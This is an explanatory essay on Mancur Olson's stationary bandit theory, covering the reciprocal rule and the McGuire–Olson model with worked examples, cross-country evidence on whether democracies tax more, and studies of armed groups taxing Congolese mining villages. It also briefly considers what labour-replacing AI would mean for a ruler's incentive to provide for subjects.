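# Stationary Bandits and Encompassing Interests: Why Rulers Provide for Subjects, and Whether They Would Without Needing Them

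## From roving to stationary bandits: the theory in outline

The theory of the stationary bandit is an account, from economics and political science, of why people who rule by force still keep order and pay for roads, courts and other things their subjects need. The American economist Mancur Olson (1932–1998) developed it in the 1990s. He assumed that rulers care only about their own take, but argued that a ruler who holds a territory securely and lives by taxing it will still protect its people, because he gets a share of whatever they produce. Olson meant this to explain how large societies come to have governments, and why their members usually do better under a greedy ruler than under none.

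### The warlord and the White Wolf

Olson writes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that the idea came to him while he was reading about a Chinese warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China. Each led an armed band, conquered some territory, declared himself its lord, taxed the population heavily and pocketed much of the money. Feng was unusual in how much he used his army to fight bandits, and he defeated the fairly large force of a bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

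This preference seems odd. White Wolf robbed people and left, while Feng robbed the same people year after year with no better claim to legitimacy, so one might expect victims to prefer White Wolf. The story is useful for introducing a theory but is weak evidence, because Olson himself qualifies it with "apparently" and gives no figures for taxes or harvests under Feng. Still, the preference is easy to believe, and it needs explaining.

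A *roving bandit* plunders and moves on, so he has no interest in what his victims produce later. A *stationary bandit* holds a territory, monopolises theft there and takes it as regular taxes. The terms describe a bandit's situation, not his manners or title, so a crowned king with a divine right to rule can be a stationary bandit. Olson thought that most governments larger than a tribe began with one.

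### Why large groups do not simply agree to keep the peace

According to the older social contract theory, government begins when people see that violence ruins everyone and agree to stop. Olson accepts half of this. Where anyone can steal, victims lose what the thief takes and also their reason to produce more, so people produce little and everyone is poor. Ending that condition brings gains so large that everyone could share in them. But he denies that a large population will end it by agreement.

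The difficulty is that a peaceful order is what economists call a *public good*. In *Organizational Behavior and Economic Growth* (1986), Bjørn Erik Rasch and Rune Sørensen of the University of Oslo quote Olson's 1965 definition: if one person in a group consumes such a good, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others. Roads, courts and defence against raiders come close enough to count. In the theory of rulers, these goods also matter because they raise output. Olson's bandit pays for a road because it brings more grain to market. The theory gives him no reason to pay for anything that makes his subjects happier without also making them more productive. That restriction is easy to overlook while people live by their work, because safety and good roads make them both happier and more productive.

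In a society of a million people, someone who stands watch at night or risks his life against raiders takes on all the effort and danger himself but receives about a millionth of the benefit. He is safe anyway if enough others keep watch, and his own effort won't save him if nobody else does. A person who counts only his own gains and losses therefore won't keep watch, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody will.

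Bargaining doesn't solve the problem either, as Olson explains in *collective action* (2008), his entry in an economics dictionary. When two firms lobby for the same subsidy, each notices if the other stops paying and can respond. In a group of a million, one person's refusal to contribute has no perceptible effect on anyone, so nobody has a reason to bargain with him. Large groups that do act nearly always have selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that fall on individuals according to whether they did their part. A trade union may make membership a condition of getting the job. Taxes serve the same purpose for a government, but they require someone who can already make people pay, and a population without a government has no such person.

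Small groups escape the problem. Hunting and gathering bands typically have 50 to 100 members, including children, or a handful of families. Each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit from peace, and each can make its own cooperation depend on its neighbours'. Anthropologists find that such bands mostly keep order by consent, many without even a chief. Olson adds that foraging peoples had little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive who forages produces too little beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Ruling over others became profitable only when farming produced a surplus to take.

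"No one has ever found a large society", Olson writes, that obtained order by agreement among its members. He may well be right about the history, but his reasoning would also rule out collective action that has happened. In 1989 huge crowds marched against the communist governments of Eastern Europe, although each marcher had a tiny effect on the outcome and faced real danger. People do sometimes act together out of conviction, against their private interest. It is harder to think of a case where conviction alone maintained a police force and courts for generations, which is the kind of case relevant to the origin of government.

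### Why it pays a bandit to settle

Olson proposes that bandits, rather than agreement, produce order in large populations. Roving bands take whatever they find, so people produce little that anyone could carry off, and the bands find little to steal. Suppose the leader of one band is strong enough to seize a valley and keep the others out. According to McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, a reprint of their 1996 article, he should then make it clear that he will take only a given percentage of output. The farmers now keep part of every extra sack of grain, so they grow more. Since no other thief can reach their savings, they also have a reason to save and invest, which makes the next harvest larger still. The leader therefore collects more from this tax than he would by taking everything from farmers who produce little.

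The same calculation gives the ruler a reason to forbid murder and maiming, since every subject is a taxpayer. It also gives him a reason to spend some of his receipts on public goods, wherever they raise taxable output by enough. How much he takes and how much he spends both depend on the size of his share.

The bandit has reason to limit his theft only if he has a monopoly on it. If two bands worked the same valley, each would take whatever the other left behind, and restraint would be pointless. He must also expect to stay, because a ruler who thinks he will be gone by next year has the same incentives as a roving bandit.

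Olson says the settled bandit has acquired an *encompassing interest*, a stake in a society's total output large enough that its holder gains from raising that output. Feng had such a stake because he took a share of everything a village produced in tax for as long as he held it, while White Wolf had no stake in a village he would never see again. Adam Smith used the image of an invisible hand to describe how traders who seek their own profit end up serving other people. Olson applies it to bandits, and calls a bandit's decision to "settle down, wear a crown, and replace anarchy with government" the first blessing of the invisible hand.

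Some writers had spoken of the "predatory state", but Olson thought the phrase misleading even for dictatorships. His stationary bandit is much more like a rancher, who makes sure his cattle have protection and water, than like a wolf hunting elk. The comparison works partly because it is unflattering. A rancher takes as much from the herd as he profitably can, and Olson insists that the same self-interest that leads the ruler to provide order also leads him to extract the largest surplus he can from his subjects. The rancher waters his cattle because of what they will sell for, and the argument doesn't require him to care about them.

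### Where the idea came from

Olson's idea that the size of a group's stake decides how much harm it is willing to do came from his work on lobbies, and he added the bandits later. His first major book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), contains the argument about large groups given above. In *Remembering Mancur Olson* (2015), his friend and later co-author Martin McGuire recalls a lunch at the University of Maryland in the mid-1970s. Olson suggested that a perfectly competitive market society and a perfectly managed socialist one would both be free of the damage that pressure groups do, which seemed to imply that the damage must be worst somewhere in between. Others at the table objected, and the notion of "encompassing groups" came out of the dispute.

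Olson used the idea of an encompassing interest in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) to explain why some rich economies stagnate. A lobby that represents a small part of a country keeps everything it wins from a subsidy or a price-fixing deal, but bears only a small share of the resulting loss. Olson compared such groups to wrestlers fighting over the contents of a china shop, who "destroy more than they carry away", in *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, a summary of the book published in Resources. An organisation whose members make up much of society bears much of the loss itself, so it has more reason to avoid causing it. One of his cases was Sweden, where practically all unionised manual workers belonged to a single organisation, as the Econlib biography of Olson notes. Its economy grew well after the Second World War, although no invasion or revolution had removed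 its lobbies.

Norway was another of Olson's cases, but Rasch and Sørensen were not persuaded by his reasoning. They pointed out that where a country has several large organisations, each may do best by grabbing what it can while the others hold back. Game theorists call this situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A big stake therefore doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour. The objection seems fair for unions and employers' federations, but a warlord without rivals has nobody else to leave the restraint to. So Olson's idea is more convincing for a single ruler than for the organisations he first had in mind, and it weakens again wherever several powers draw on the same population.

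Olson introduced the stationary bandit in 1990, at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in honour of the economist Thomas Schelling. He started from Edward Banfield's study of a poor village in southern Italy, where a monarchist had told Banfield that a king owns his country and looks after it as a homeowner looks after the wiring. In Olson's version, the king was a roving bandit who settled down. McGuire writes that many in the audience would forget the economics, but few would forget the "stationary bandit". The talk was published in 1991, and the article that discusses Feng followed in 1993. In 1996 McGuire and Olson published the mathematical version, which also compares the autocrat with a ruling majority that earns income in the market.

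Olson died suddenly in February 1998, and the book he had been drafting came out in 2000 as *Power and Prosperity*. In *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, Rosser describes how Olson's emphasis had changed by then. The 1982 book was largely about how special interests clog up stable democracies, while the last one ends by making individual liberties under democracy the basis of long-run growth. The stationary bandit is therefore a worst case as far as motives go, not Olson's ideal ruler, yet even he has reason to supply a surprising amount of order.

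### A parallel account: the state as a protection racket

Charles Tilly, who studied how European states formed, had also compared rulers to criminals a few years earlier. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to reduce it. Someone who charges a fair price to protect people from a danger he didn't create is a legitimate protector. By this standard, many governments are at least partly rackets. Feng would count as part protector and part racketeer, since his subjects paid him to keep White Wolf away but also because Feng's own soldiers could harm them.

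Tilly's rulers, by contrast, want to win wars. War takes money, so they have to tax regularly and help the people who can lend to them. Before the French Revolution, no European king could govern much territory with his own troops alone, so kings had to buy off or subdue the local lords. Ordinary people also resisted, which forced rulers to concede protection and accept limits on themselves. Tilly says his essay brings "no evidence worthy of the name", although it grew out of years of historical work on Western Europe.

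Olson and Tilly disagree about resistance. Olson argues that millions of people won't revolt for the same reason they won't form a social contract: each person would bear the full risk of taking part but get only a tiny share of the benefit. He notes that determined autocrats from the first pharaohs to Saddam Hussein have survived while inflicting terrible suffering. His view implies that rulers provide for subjects because they benefit from doing so, and that popular anger has little to do with it. Tilly's view implies that subjects forced rulers to provide some of what they got by resisting them.

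### If the ruler stops needing productive subjects

In Olson's theory, a ruler provides for his subjects because he takes a share of what they produce. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots able to do nearly all paid work at lower cost than people, would remove that reason, though whether AI will go that far is a separate question. A government or company that drew its income from such machines would gain almost nothing from making people safer or better schooled. It could still have an encompassing interest in total output, perhaps a bigger one than any king had, but it could act on that interest by building power stations. People would be in something like the position of the forager's captive, whose work yielded less than it took to keep him.

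Rulers can have other reasons to provide for their subjects. A ruler with a long time horizon gives more weight to future revenue, though this helps subjects only if they will have something to tax. A ruler who fears revolt can buy political quiet with jobs, services or money, as governments funded by oil have often done. Rulers have also needed people to fight for them and run their offices, and those people can refuse or demand something in return, at least until machines can do their jobs. Some rulers may simply care about their subjects. Law can require a ruler to provide for people regardless of his wishes, and ownership can give them an income that doesn't depend on their work, but each protects them only if someone can enforce it against him.

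## How a share of output makes a ruler limit taxes and pay for public goods

A ruler in Feng's position decides each year how much of the harvest to take and how much of that to put back into the territory. McGuire and Olson included both decisions in one small model.

### The ruler's two decisions

Let Y be everything the territory produces in a year, t the tax rate (the fraction of output that the ruler takes) and G the amount he spends on public goods. Output rises with G and falls as t rises. The ruler collects tY, pays for G and keeps the rest, so he chooses t and G to make this as large as possible:

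tY(G, t) − G

Y(G, t) means only that output depends on both of the ruler's choices. Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate the model in this form and state its simplifying assumptions. Everyone pays the same flat rate. The ruler never seizes tools or livestock, either because he expects to rule indefinitely or because there are none to seize. Public goods count only as inputs to production.

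Take the tax rate first, and suppose G is already settled. A small increase in t gives the ruler a larger slice of output, but it also makes output smaller, and he loses his slice of whatever people no longer produce. He should keep raising the rate until the gain and the loss cancel. If ∂Y/∂t stands for the change in output per small increase in the tax rate, which is a negative number, that happens when

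Y + t × ∂Y/∂t = 0

The tax rate is best for the ruler when raising it by one per cent would shrink output by one per cent, leaving his revenue unchanged. Economists call this the revenue-maximising rate, and it is at the top of the Laffer curve. Olson credited the idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter and thought the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun had sensed it long before. The subjects' losses affect the ruler's choice only to the extent that they reduce what he can tax.

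Now suppose the tax rate is settled and he is deciding how much to spend. One more unit of spending on roads costs him one unit. It raises output by some amount, ∂Y/∂G, but he receives only the fraction t of that increase. So he goes on spending until

t × ∂Y/∂G = 1, which is the same as ∂Y/∂G = 1/t

Under the reciprocal rule, a ruler spends on public goods until the last unit spent raises national income by the reciprocal of his share. In Olson's example, a ruler who receives a third of any increase in income spends until the last unit raises national income by three, because his third of three just repays him. He won't build a road that costs one unit and adds two to output, although the country would come out ahead. A ruler with a half share would break even on that road, and one with a larger share would profit from building it. Only his share of the increase the road brings about matters,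 so income from other sources gives him no extra reason to build it.

### A territory in numbers

Suppose that output follows the formula

Y = 80(1 − t)√G

The numbers are invented. The factor (1 − t) makes output fall in a straight line as the tax rises, reaching zero when the ruler takes everything. The square root gives public spending diminishing returns: to double output at a given tax rate, the ruler has to spend four times as much. With no public spending there is no output, which is a harsh version of anarchy. Azfar and McGuire use the same formula without the 80 in an example, and their autocrat sets the same tax rate.

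His revenue is 80t(1 − t)√G. Whatever he spends, this is largest at t = 1/2, where t(1 − t) is 0.25, compared with 0.24 at a rate of 40 or 60 per cent. So the ruler takes half, his revenue is 20√G, and he has 20√G − G left after paying for public goods. That surplus is largest at G = 100, where it is also 100. If he spent 81 or 121, it would be 99.

Output is then 400. The ruler collects 200, spends 100 on public goods and keeps 100, while his subjects keep the other 200. One more unit of public spending would add two units to output, as the reciprocal rule requires for a ruler with a half share.

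At the same 50 per cent tax rate, output minus the cost of public goods would be highest at G = 400. Output would be 800 and the subjects would keep 400, but the ruler would spend all his revenue of 400 on public goods and have nothing left. He therefore spends only 100, and his subjects keep 200. They are still far better off than they would be with no public goods, when they would produce and keep nothing. Most of the argument about whether Olson's ruler is a good thing is over whether to compare that 200 with zero or with 400.

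The comparison with 400 is a little unfair to the autocrat, because the example treats extra output as pure gain. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, lets people choose how many hours to work. With his standard production function, the autocrat's last unit of public spending would add exactly one unit to output if everyone kept working the same hours. Any further increase comes from people working longer because better roads have made work pay more, and output figures don't subtract the burden of those extra hours.

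Letting subjects tax themselves to make up the shortfall may not help them. Azfar and McGuire consider an autocrat who lets one province elect its own government, with the power to tax and to spend everything it raises on public goods. They prove that a provincial government that cared only about its people would levy no tax and provide no public goods of its own. Suppose the voters add a local tax of 5 per cent of output and spend it all on roads, while the ruler goes on as before. Spending on public goods rises from 100 to about 120, but the extra tax lowers output by more than the roads raise it. Output falls from 400 to 394, and people keep 177 instead of 200. The ruler's tax is already so high that any addition to it does more harm than good. The proof assumes that the province taxes the same output as the ruler and is not much better than he is at building roads. If it were much better,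 a local tax spent on roads could help its people.

### When the rulers also earn a living

The autocrat in the model lives entirely on taxes. A ruling majority is different, because its members also have farms, jobs and businesses. Call the share of market income that they earn F. McGuire assumes that they own the same share of capital, so F needn't come from wages alone. They receive F directly, and through the tax they also take a fraction t of what everyone else earns. They pay the tax too, but that money comes back to them. Their total share of output is therefore

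S = F + (1 − F)t

and they choose t and G to make SY − G as large as possible. An autocrat is the case where F is zero and S is simply the tax rate.

Olson expects a majority to tax less than an autocrat because its members earn part of the output that a tax cut adds. At the revenue-maximising rate, a tiny cut leaves revenue almost unchanged, since the growth in output nearly makes up for the lower rate. An autocrat therefore has no reason to make the cut, but a majority does. In the example, a cut from 50 to 49 per cent with public spending held at 100 raises output from 400 to 408, and revenue drops by less than 0.1. The after-tax earnings of a group with a fifth of market income rise by about 1.6, so the group would cut the tax, and then cut it further.

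For the example formula, the majority's best tax rate works out as (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F), as long as that brings in enough to pay for the public goods it wants. The results look like this:

| Who rules | Tax rate | Spent on public goods | Output | Tax money the rulers keep | Everyone's earnings after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat with no market income | 50% | 100 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Majority earning a fifth of market income | 37.5% | 156 | 625 | 78 | 391 |
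| Majority earning a third or more | 25% | 225 | 900 | 0 | 675 |

People outside the majority gain a great deal from these changes. When the majority earns a fifth of market income, the outsiders earn the other four-fifths and keep about 312 after tax, compared with 160 under the autocrat.

At F = 1/3 the majority stops redistributing to itself. The 25 per cent tax raises 225, all of which goes to public goods. A majority with a larger share would like lower taxes and more public goods, but the lower taxes wouldn't pay for them, so it makes the same choice. McGuire and Olson call such a group a *super-encompassing interest*. It earns so much of society's market income that it gains nothing by taxing others for its own benefit, and it sets the tax and spending that the whole population would have agreed on. The one-third threshold comes from this formula and would differ in another economy.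 McGuire and Olson prove the general result and say that such a group provides an "ideal level of public goods", meaning ideal for a government whose taxes discourage production. If the majority in the example could raise money without discouraging production, it would spend 1,600 on public goods.

This result protects a minority that has no vote and no rights, but it depends heavily on the flat tax. The majority holds back because a tax that weakens outsiders' incentives also weakens its own. If it could tax outsiders at a special rate, it would have the same reason as an autocrat to tax them heavily. Governments have also found ways to exploit outsiders without a tax. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) cites South Africa before 1994, where the white minority's government restricted the jobs black people could hold and the places they could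 live, in order to push down their wages. White South Africans may well have earned enough to count as super-encompassing under a flat tax, but that would not have protected black workers, because the restrictions did not fall on white South Africans.

F is also a share of income, which may be very different from a share of votes. A few rich families can have a larger F than a majority made up of poor people. McGuire and Olson treat every government as a mixture of selfish autocracy and ideal democracy, in proportions set by F. An unelected elite can therefore be closer to ideal democracy than an elected government.

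In the table, lower taxes go together with more public goods. Azfar and McGuire say only that a democracy "ordinarily" provides more than an autocrat, and McGuire gives an exception. People whom a ruler has made poor may respond by working longer hours. Roads and courts are more productive when more people are at work, so the ruler has reason to build more of them. He can then provide more public goods than a government that served everyone, though his subjects are poorer and work harder, so extensive public works are weak evidence that a ruler taxes lightly.

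### Lobbies and other narrow interests

The reciprocal rule also describes when a group stops taking. A ruling group that takes one more unit from other people gains that unit but bears its own share, S, of the output this destroys. It breaks even when the last unit it takes reduces society's output by 1/S units. An autocrat with a half share therefore stops when taking one more dollar would reduce national income by two dollars. In Olson's example, a majority earns three-fifths of national income in the market and transfers another fifth to itself. Its stake is four-fifths, so it stops when taking the last dollar reduces national income by $1.25.

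Olson thought a typical American lobby represented less than 1 per cent of the country's capacity to earn income. Suppose an association with 1 per cent wins an import quota worth $1 million to its members. They bear about 1 per cent of what the quota costs the country, so they come out ahead until that cost reaches $100 million. An autocrat who understood such a deal would refuse it, because he would bear half of the loss.

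The figure of one hundred is a limit on how much waste the lobby would tolerate. Olson doesn't estimate how much waste lobbies cause, and some favours cost society little more than they are worth to the people who get them. But the arithmetic explains why he refused to say that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships. If narrow groups each control the policies they care about, nobody in the government has much reason to consider the total cost. Olson had the same worry about the small parties that proportional representation tends to produce.

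### Do majorities take less than autocrats?

Azfar and McGuire predict that, other things equal, an autocrat always taxes more than a democracy that acts for all its citizens. Olson believed that history supported his view of autocrats. He named the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman Empire as governments that collected all they could, but he gave no figures.

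In modern data, however, the economist Eli Dourado found that more democratic countries had larger public sectors. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, he compared government spending in 162 countries with a standard index of democracy. For a country of average wealth, his estimates imply that a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 per cent of GDP and a completely democratic one about 37.5 per cent. The pattern held when he used taxes instead of spending and when he allowed for income per person.

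Democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways, so a better test is to follow the same countries as they change. Acemoglu and colleagues did this with data from 1960 onwards. In their preferred estimates, becoming a democracy raises tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16 per cent of its previous level in the long run. A simpler calculation, with an effect of 15 per cent, puts the increase at 2.4 percentage points. This is far less than Dourado's gap of 13 points, which suggests that much of his gap comes from other differences between countries. Acemoglu and colleagues don't claim to have shown that democracy causes the increase, and earlier work by Gil, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, which compared countries at one point in time, found no relationship between democracy and policy. Garcia and von Haldenwang (2015), in *Do democracies tax more?*, studied 131 countries between 1990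 and 2008 and found that the type of regime mattered but that taxation didn't rise steadily with democracy. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but none of these findings matches a pattern in which autocrats tax at 50 per cent and majorities at 25 or 37.5.

One defence of the theory is that total taxation is the wrong thing to look at, because Olson's majority redistributes less to itself than a dictator does but may tax a lot to pay for things that everyone uses. Some of the evidence fits. Acemoglu and colleagues found that secondary school enrolment rose after countries became democratic, while inequality showed no reliable change. *Do Dictatorships Redistribute More?* (Kammas and Sarantides, 2015) compared income inequality before and after taxes and transfers in up to 144 countries, and concluded that dictatorships do redistribute more. This supports the theory less than it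 seems to, because the study measured how far taxes and transfers narrow the gap between rich and poor, whereas the redistribution in Olson's theory goes to the ruler and, if spent on palaces, for example, would barely affect that measure.

The more basic problem with the defence is that Olson's autocrat is supposed to tax at the revenue-maximising rate already. A democracy in the same economy would collect less money at a higher rate, so it would have no reason to set one, however much it wanted schools and hospitals. A wish for public services can therefore explain why a democracy taxes nearly as much as an autocrat, but not why it would tax more, unless the services themselves make people more willing or able to pay. Where democracies do tax more, either real autocrats tax less than they could, perhaps because they fear revolt, or the most they can collect is lower than the most a democracy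 can.

There is good evidence that the tax rate that raises the most revenue depends on a government's ability to collect. *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates* (Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel, 2024) studied a property tax in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2018 the provincial government randomly assigned 38,028 property owners either the usual bill or one that was 17, 33 or 50 per cent lower. Only 5.6 per cent of owners paid the full bill, compared with 10 per cent of those who got a third off and 13 per cent of those who got half off. The researchers estimated that revenue would be highest at 66 per cent of the usual rate. This revenue-maximizing rate was 41 per cent higher among owners whose tax letter mentioned the consequences of not paying. Replacing the weakest quarter of tax collectors with average ones would raise it by about as much.

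People in Kananga responded to high taxes by not paying, while Olson's farmers respond by growing less, but both responses limit how much a ruler can collect. An autocrat with few competent officials might therefore collect a small share of GDP and still be taking everything he can. Governments in the poorest countries collect about 10 per cent of GDP, against 40 per cent in rich ones. The trial is a little awkward for the theory, because the government had been charging well above the rate that would have raised the most money. It took part because the governor and his officials suspected this, so rulers may want to maximise revenue without knowing how. Bergeron and colleagues warn that their results apply to fragile states where few people pay formal taxes, so we can infer little from them about a dictatorship with a capable bureaucracy.

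Weak tax collection probably explains part of Dourado's gap, even though he allowed for income, because countries with similar incomes can have very different tax offices. It is a less convincing explanation of Acemoglu and colleagues' result, because they compared each country with itself, which removes any lasting difference in capacity. Weak collection could explain their result only if democracy made taxes easier to collect, which is possible. Kenny and Winer (2006) found, in a sample of 100 regimes, that democracies rely substantially more on personal income tax, and that governments lean towards the taxes that are cheaper to administer. Perhaps people report their incomes more readily to a government they have chosen, but the finding doesn't establish that.

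Official tax figures can also miss much of what an autocrat takes. Olson thought that Stalin's system of hidden taxes let communist regimes take a larger share of output for their own purposes than any other governments had. South Africa's restrictions on black workers moved income from one group to another without being recorded as a tax. If such methods are more common in autocracies, tax records make autocrats look more restrained than they are.

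The most interesting defence is that many real autocracies aren't run by Olson's autocrat. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that the rich tend to dominate undemocratic governments. They start from a model by Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, in which giving the vote to poorer people raises taxes, because voters with below-average incomes gain from a tax whose proceeds everyone shares equally. This seems to contradict Olson's prediction because the two models assume different rulers. Meltzer and Richard's rich elite pays much of the tax itself, whereas Olson's autocrat only collects it.

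McGuire and Olson's own model can produce the rise in taxes under democracy that the data suggest. Suppose that an elite earning 40 per cent of market income governs the territory in the example. It is a super-encompassing interest, so it taxes at 25 per cent. If power then passes to a poor majority that earns 20 per cent of market income, the tax rate rises to 37.5 per cent and the majority starts transferring money to itself.

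This defence gives up any general claim that dictatorships tax more than democracies. The remaining claim covers only rulers who earn little or nothing in the market. To test it, researchers would need to know how much of a country's market income its ruling group earns, but the cross-country comparisons sort governments by how democratic they are.

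## How security and taxable output decide between plunder and government

McGuire and Olson's ruler takes a share of the harvest every year but never takes his subjects' ploughs, cattle or savings. Olson noted that real monarchs and dictators had seized property, refused to repay loans and debased the coinage too many times to count. He thought this could be rational, because a ruler who expects a short reign can gain more by seizing what his subjects own than by taxing what they earn from it.

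### When seizing pays better than taxing

Suppose a miller owns a mill worth 100 and pays the ruler 5 a year in tax on it. The ruler could instead seize the mill and sell it for 100. According to Olson, an autocrat gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax he expects to collect from it during his reign, so the ruler has to compare the 100 with what the future taxes are worth to him.

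He prefers money now to money later, which economists express as a yearly discount rate, r. There is also a chance each year, h, that somebody overthrows him and collects the tax instead. If both stay the same from year to year, a tax of 5 a year is worth about 5/(r + h) to him today. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the sums come out like this:

| Yearly risk of overthrow | Average time left in power | Value of future taxes | What pays better |
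|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 125 | Taxing |
| 3% | 33 years | 100 | No difference |
| 10% | 10 years | 42 | Seizing |

The ruler is equally greedy in every row, and only his time horizon changes.

Very few dictators can expect to rule for another 33 years, the break-even point in this example, so if the mill were typical, nearly all of them would confiscate everything. One reason they don't is that a seized asset rarely fetches its full value. A mill earns little without the miller, and a buyer won't pay much for something the ruler has just shown he is willing to take. If the ruler could get only 40 for the mill, he would go on taxing it even with a 10 per cent risk of overthrow. Cattle and coins are easier to sell, so an insecure ruler will probably seize those first. Seizing one mill also frightens the owners of the others, who stop repairing and building, so the ruler loses tax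 on those as well.

Confiscation can also be partial. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) models a bandit who decides every year how much to take from a village whose wealth grows at a steady rate. The more likely he is to lose the village for good, the more he takes now, and if he is certain to lose it, he takes everything. He helps the village grow richer only if he has a good chance of keeping it.

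The size of the tax matters as much as the time horizon. Some people imagine a future AI system as a ruler whom nobody could ever overthrow. If the mill brought in only 1 a year in tax, even such a ruler would do better to seize it, because the tax would be worth only 50.

### Why subjects doubt a ruler's promise

Suppose the miller is considering building a second mill. A ruler with a 2 per cent risk of overthrow would like him to build it, since it would bring in more tax, so he promises never to seize it. He may well mean it, but Olson points out that nobody can hold an autocrat to his word, because a ruler whom a judge could overrule would no longer be an autocrat.

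In *Proprietary Public Finance*, Skaperdas (2011) compares the ruler with a security firm such as Brinks. People can hire armed guards from Brinks without much fear that the guards will rob them, because they can sue the firm and the police can arrest its staff. The ruler's subjects have no court or police force to turn to except his own. Skaperdas expects them to disbelieve any promised tax rate that is far below what the ruler could take by force, and to defend themselves against him much as they would against bandits. They might bury their silver or keep their wealth in animals they can drive into the hills. These precautions take work and reduce output, so the ruler loses tax revenue even if he meant to keep his promise.

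The miller also has to consider that the ruler's situation may change. If the ruler discovers a plot in the army next spring, his yearly risk might jump from 2 to 10 per cent, and keeping a promise that suited him when he made it would then cost him money. An autocrat could therefore gain from someone with the power to stop him from breaking it. Skaperdas cites work by the economist Roger Myerson in which rulers do better when there are checks on their power. But anyone strong enough to enforce a promise against the ruler might also be strong enough to replace him.

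However loyal his army is, a king of 75 has few years of tax to look forward to, so his horizon is short unless he also cares about what his heir will collect. Olson used this to explain why hereditary rule has been so common, although a king's eldest son is very unlikely to be the ablest candidate. A father who expects his son to inherit has a reason to leave the mills alone. A known heir also makes a fight over the succession less likely, so subjects have less reason to fear a series of short-lived rulers. This may help explain why some subjects sincerely wished their king a long life. Olson still thought that succession in autocracies was so uncertain that they would rarely perform well economically for more than a generation.

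### Coltan, gold and where armed groups settled

Early states left few records of how they began, because states produce most records. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, however, the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s, and researchers have been able to ask people what happened next. Many armed groups moved in or formed there. Some robbed villages and left, while others stayed, collected taxes and judged disputes.

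Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, compared two minerals to find out what makes such groups settle. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner can dig about 20 kilograms in a day and carriers bring it out in sacks, so an armed man at a roadblock can see what there is to tax. A gold miner finds 10 grams at most on a typical day and can hide or even swallow it.

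In 2000 the coming launch of Sony's PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan. The price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram and collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose more gradually, mostly after 2006. Events on world markets drove both rises, so Sánchez de la Sierra could compare places that had each mineral with places that didn't, before and after its price rose. Ten surveyors reconstructed the year-by-year history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995. They spent a week in each village, where they trained local people as historians, interviewed six to eight households in private and then checked the accounts against each other. Villagers are unlikely to forget who ruled them, though their memories of events a decade old are bound to contain mistakes.

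When the coltan boom began in 2000, the share of coltan areas attacked rose by 65 percentage points, far more than in gold areas. But armed groups also settled at the coltan mines, where they taxed the sacks on their way out and protected the miners. They did this mainly at mines near airstrips, because coltan leaves the region by plane. When the price of gold rose, armed groups showed no clear tendency to take over the gold mines. They settled instead in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money, on average ten hours' walk from the mine. There they provided security, taxed the food market and sold permits to work in the mines.

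The effects were moderate. Sánchez de la Sierra combined control, taxation and protection at the mines into one index, and estimated that doubling the coltan price raised it by 0.16 standard deviations. Doubling the gold price raised a similar index for the villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

Armed groups therefore seem to go where there is wealth they can tax, and what they build there depends on how hard it is to tax. In gold villages, where the money passed through many hands, they set up tax offices and, by some of the estimates, courts. In coltan villages, they closed such offices and courts during the boom, probably because a roadblock at the mine brought in more for less effort. Greater wealth at these mines led to more protection there but less administration in the villages where people lived, contrary to the expectation that a richer tax base brings more government.

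Sánchez de la Sierra also asked whether villagers gained from having a stationary bandit. Nobody had records of their incomes, so he measured how many cattle households bought, how many weddings the village held and how many people moved in. Weddings are a reasonable sign of prosperity there because the groom's family has to pay for the bride. By this measure, villages were 0.24 standard deviations better off under militias from the village or region than with no stationary bandit, and 0.32 better off under units of the Congolese army running illegal protection rackets. They were no better off under armed groups from outside, most of which were linked to foreign ethnic groups. He checked the results for militias and outside groups using a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups leave. Militias again had a clearly positive effect, and outside groups didn't.

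These outsiders protected the mines they held in 62 per cent of years, as often as regional militias did, so the same amount of protection could go with very different results for people nearby. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to militias and the army caring more about the population. This doesn't fit the details perfectly, since regional militias accounted for the gain and village militias had no clear effect, even though households saw village militias as legitimate in 75 per cent of cases and regional militias in only 20 per cent. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that village militias were too weak to protect people well, in which case a group needed strength as well as some concern for the villagers.

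We can learn little about time horizons from the study. A valuable mine gives an armed group more to tax, but it also attracts rivals who may drive the group out, so the price rise could have lengthened or shortened the time a group expected to stay. Expectations probably mattered. Local traders thought the high coltan price would last and, when it fell, that the fall was temporary. Armed groups' hold on coltan mines took three to six years to fall back to the level at other mines.

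### The same rebels before and after losing their tax base

*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of the time horizon in the same region. It studies the FDLR, a rebel group that grew out of the Rwandan soldiers and militiamen who carried out the 1994 genocide. From 2005 its fighters settled in Basile, a remote district of about 3,100 square kilometres, and by 2009 they controlled most of it. They were foreigners with weak ties to the local people and a reputation for brutality, so goodwill is unlikely to explain anything they did there.

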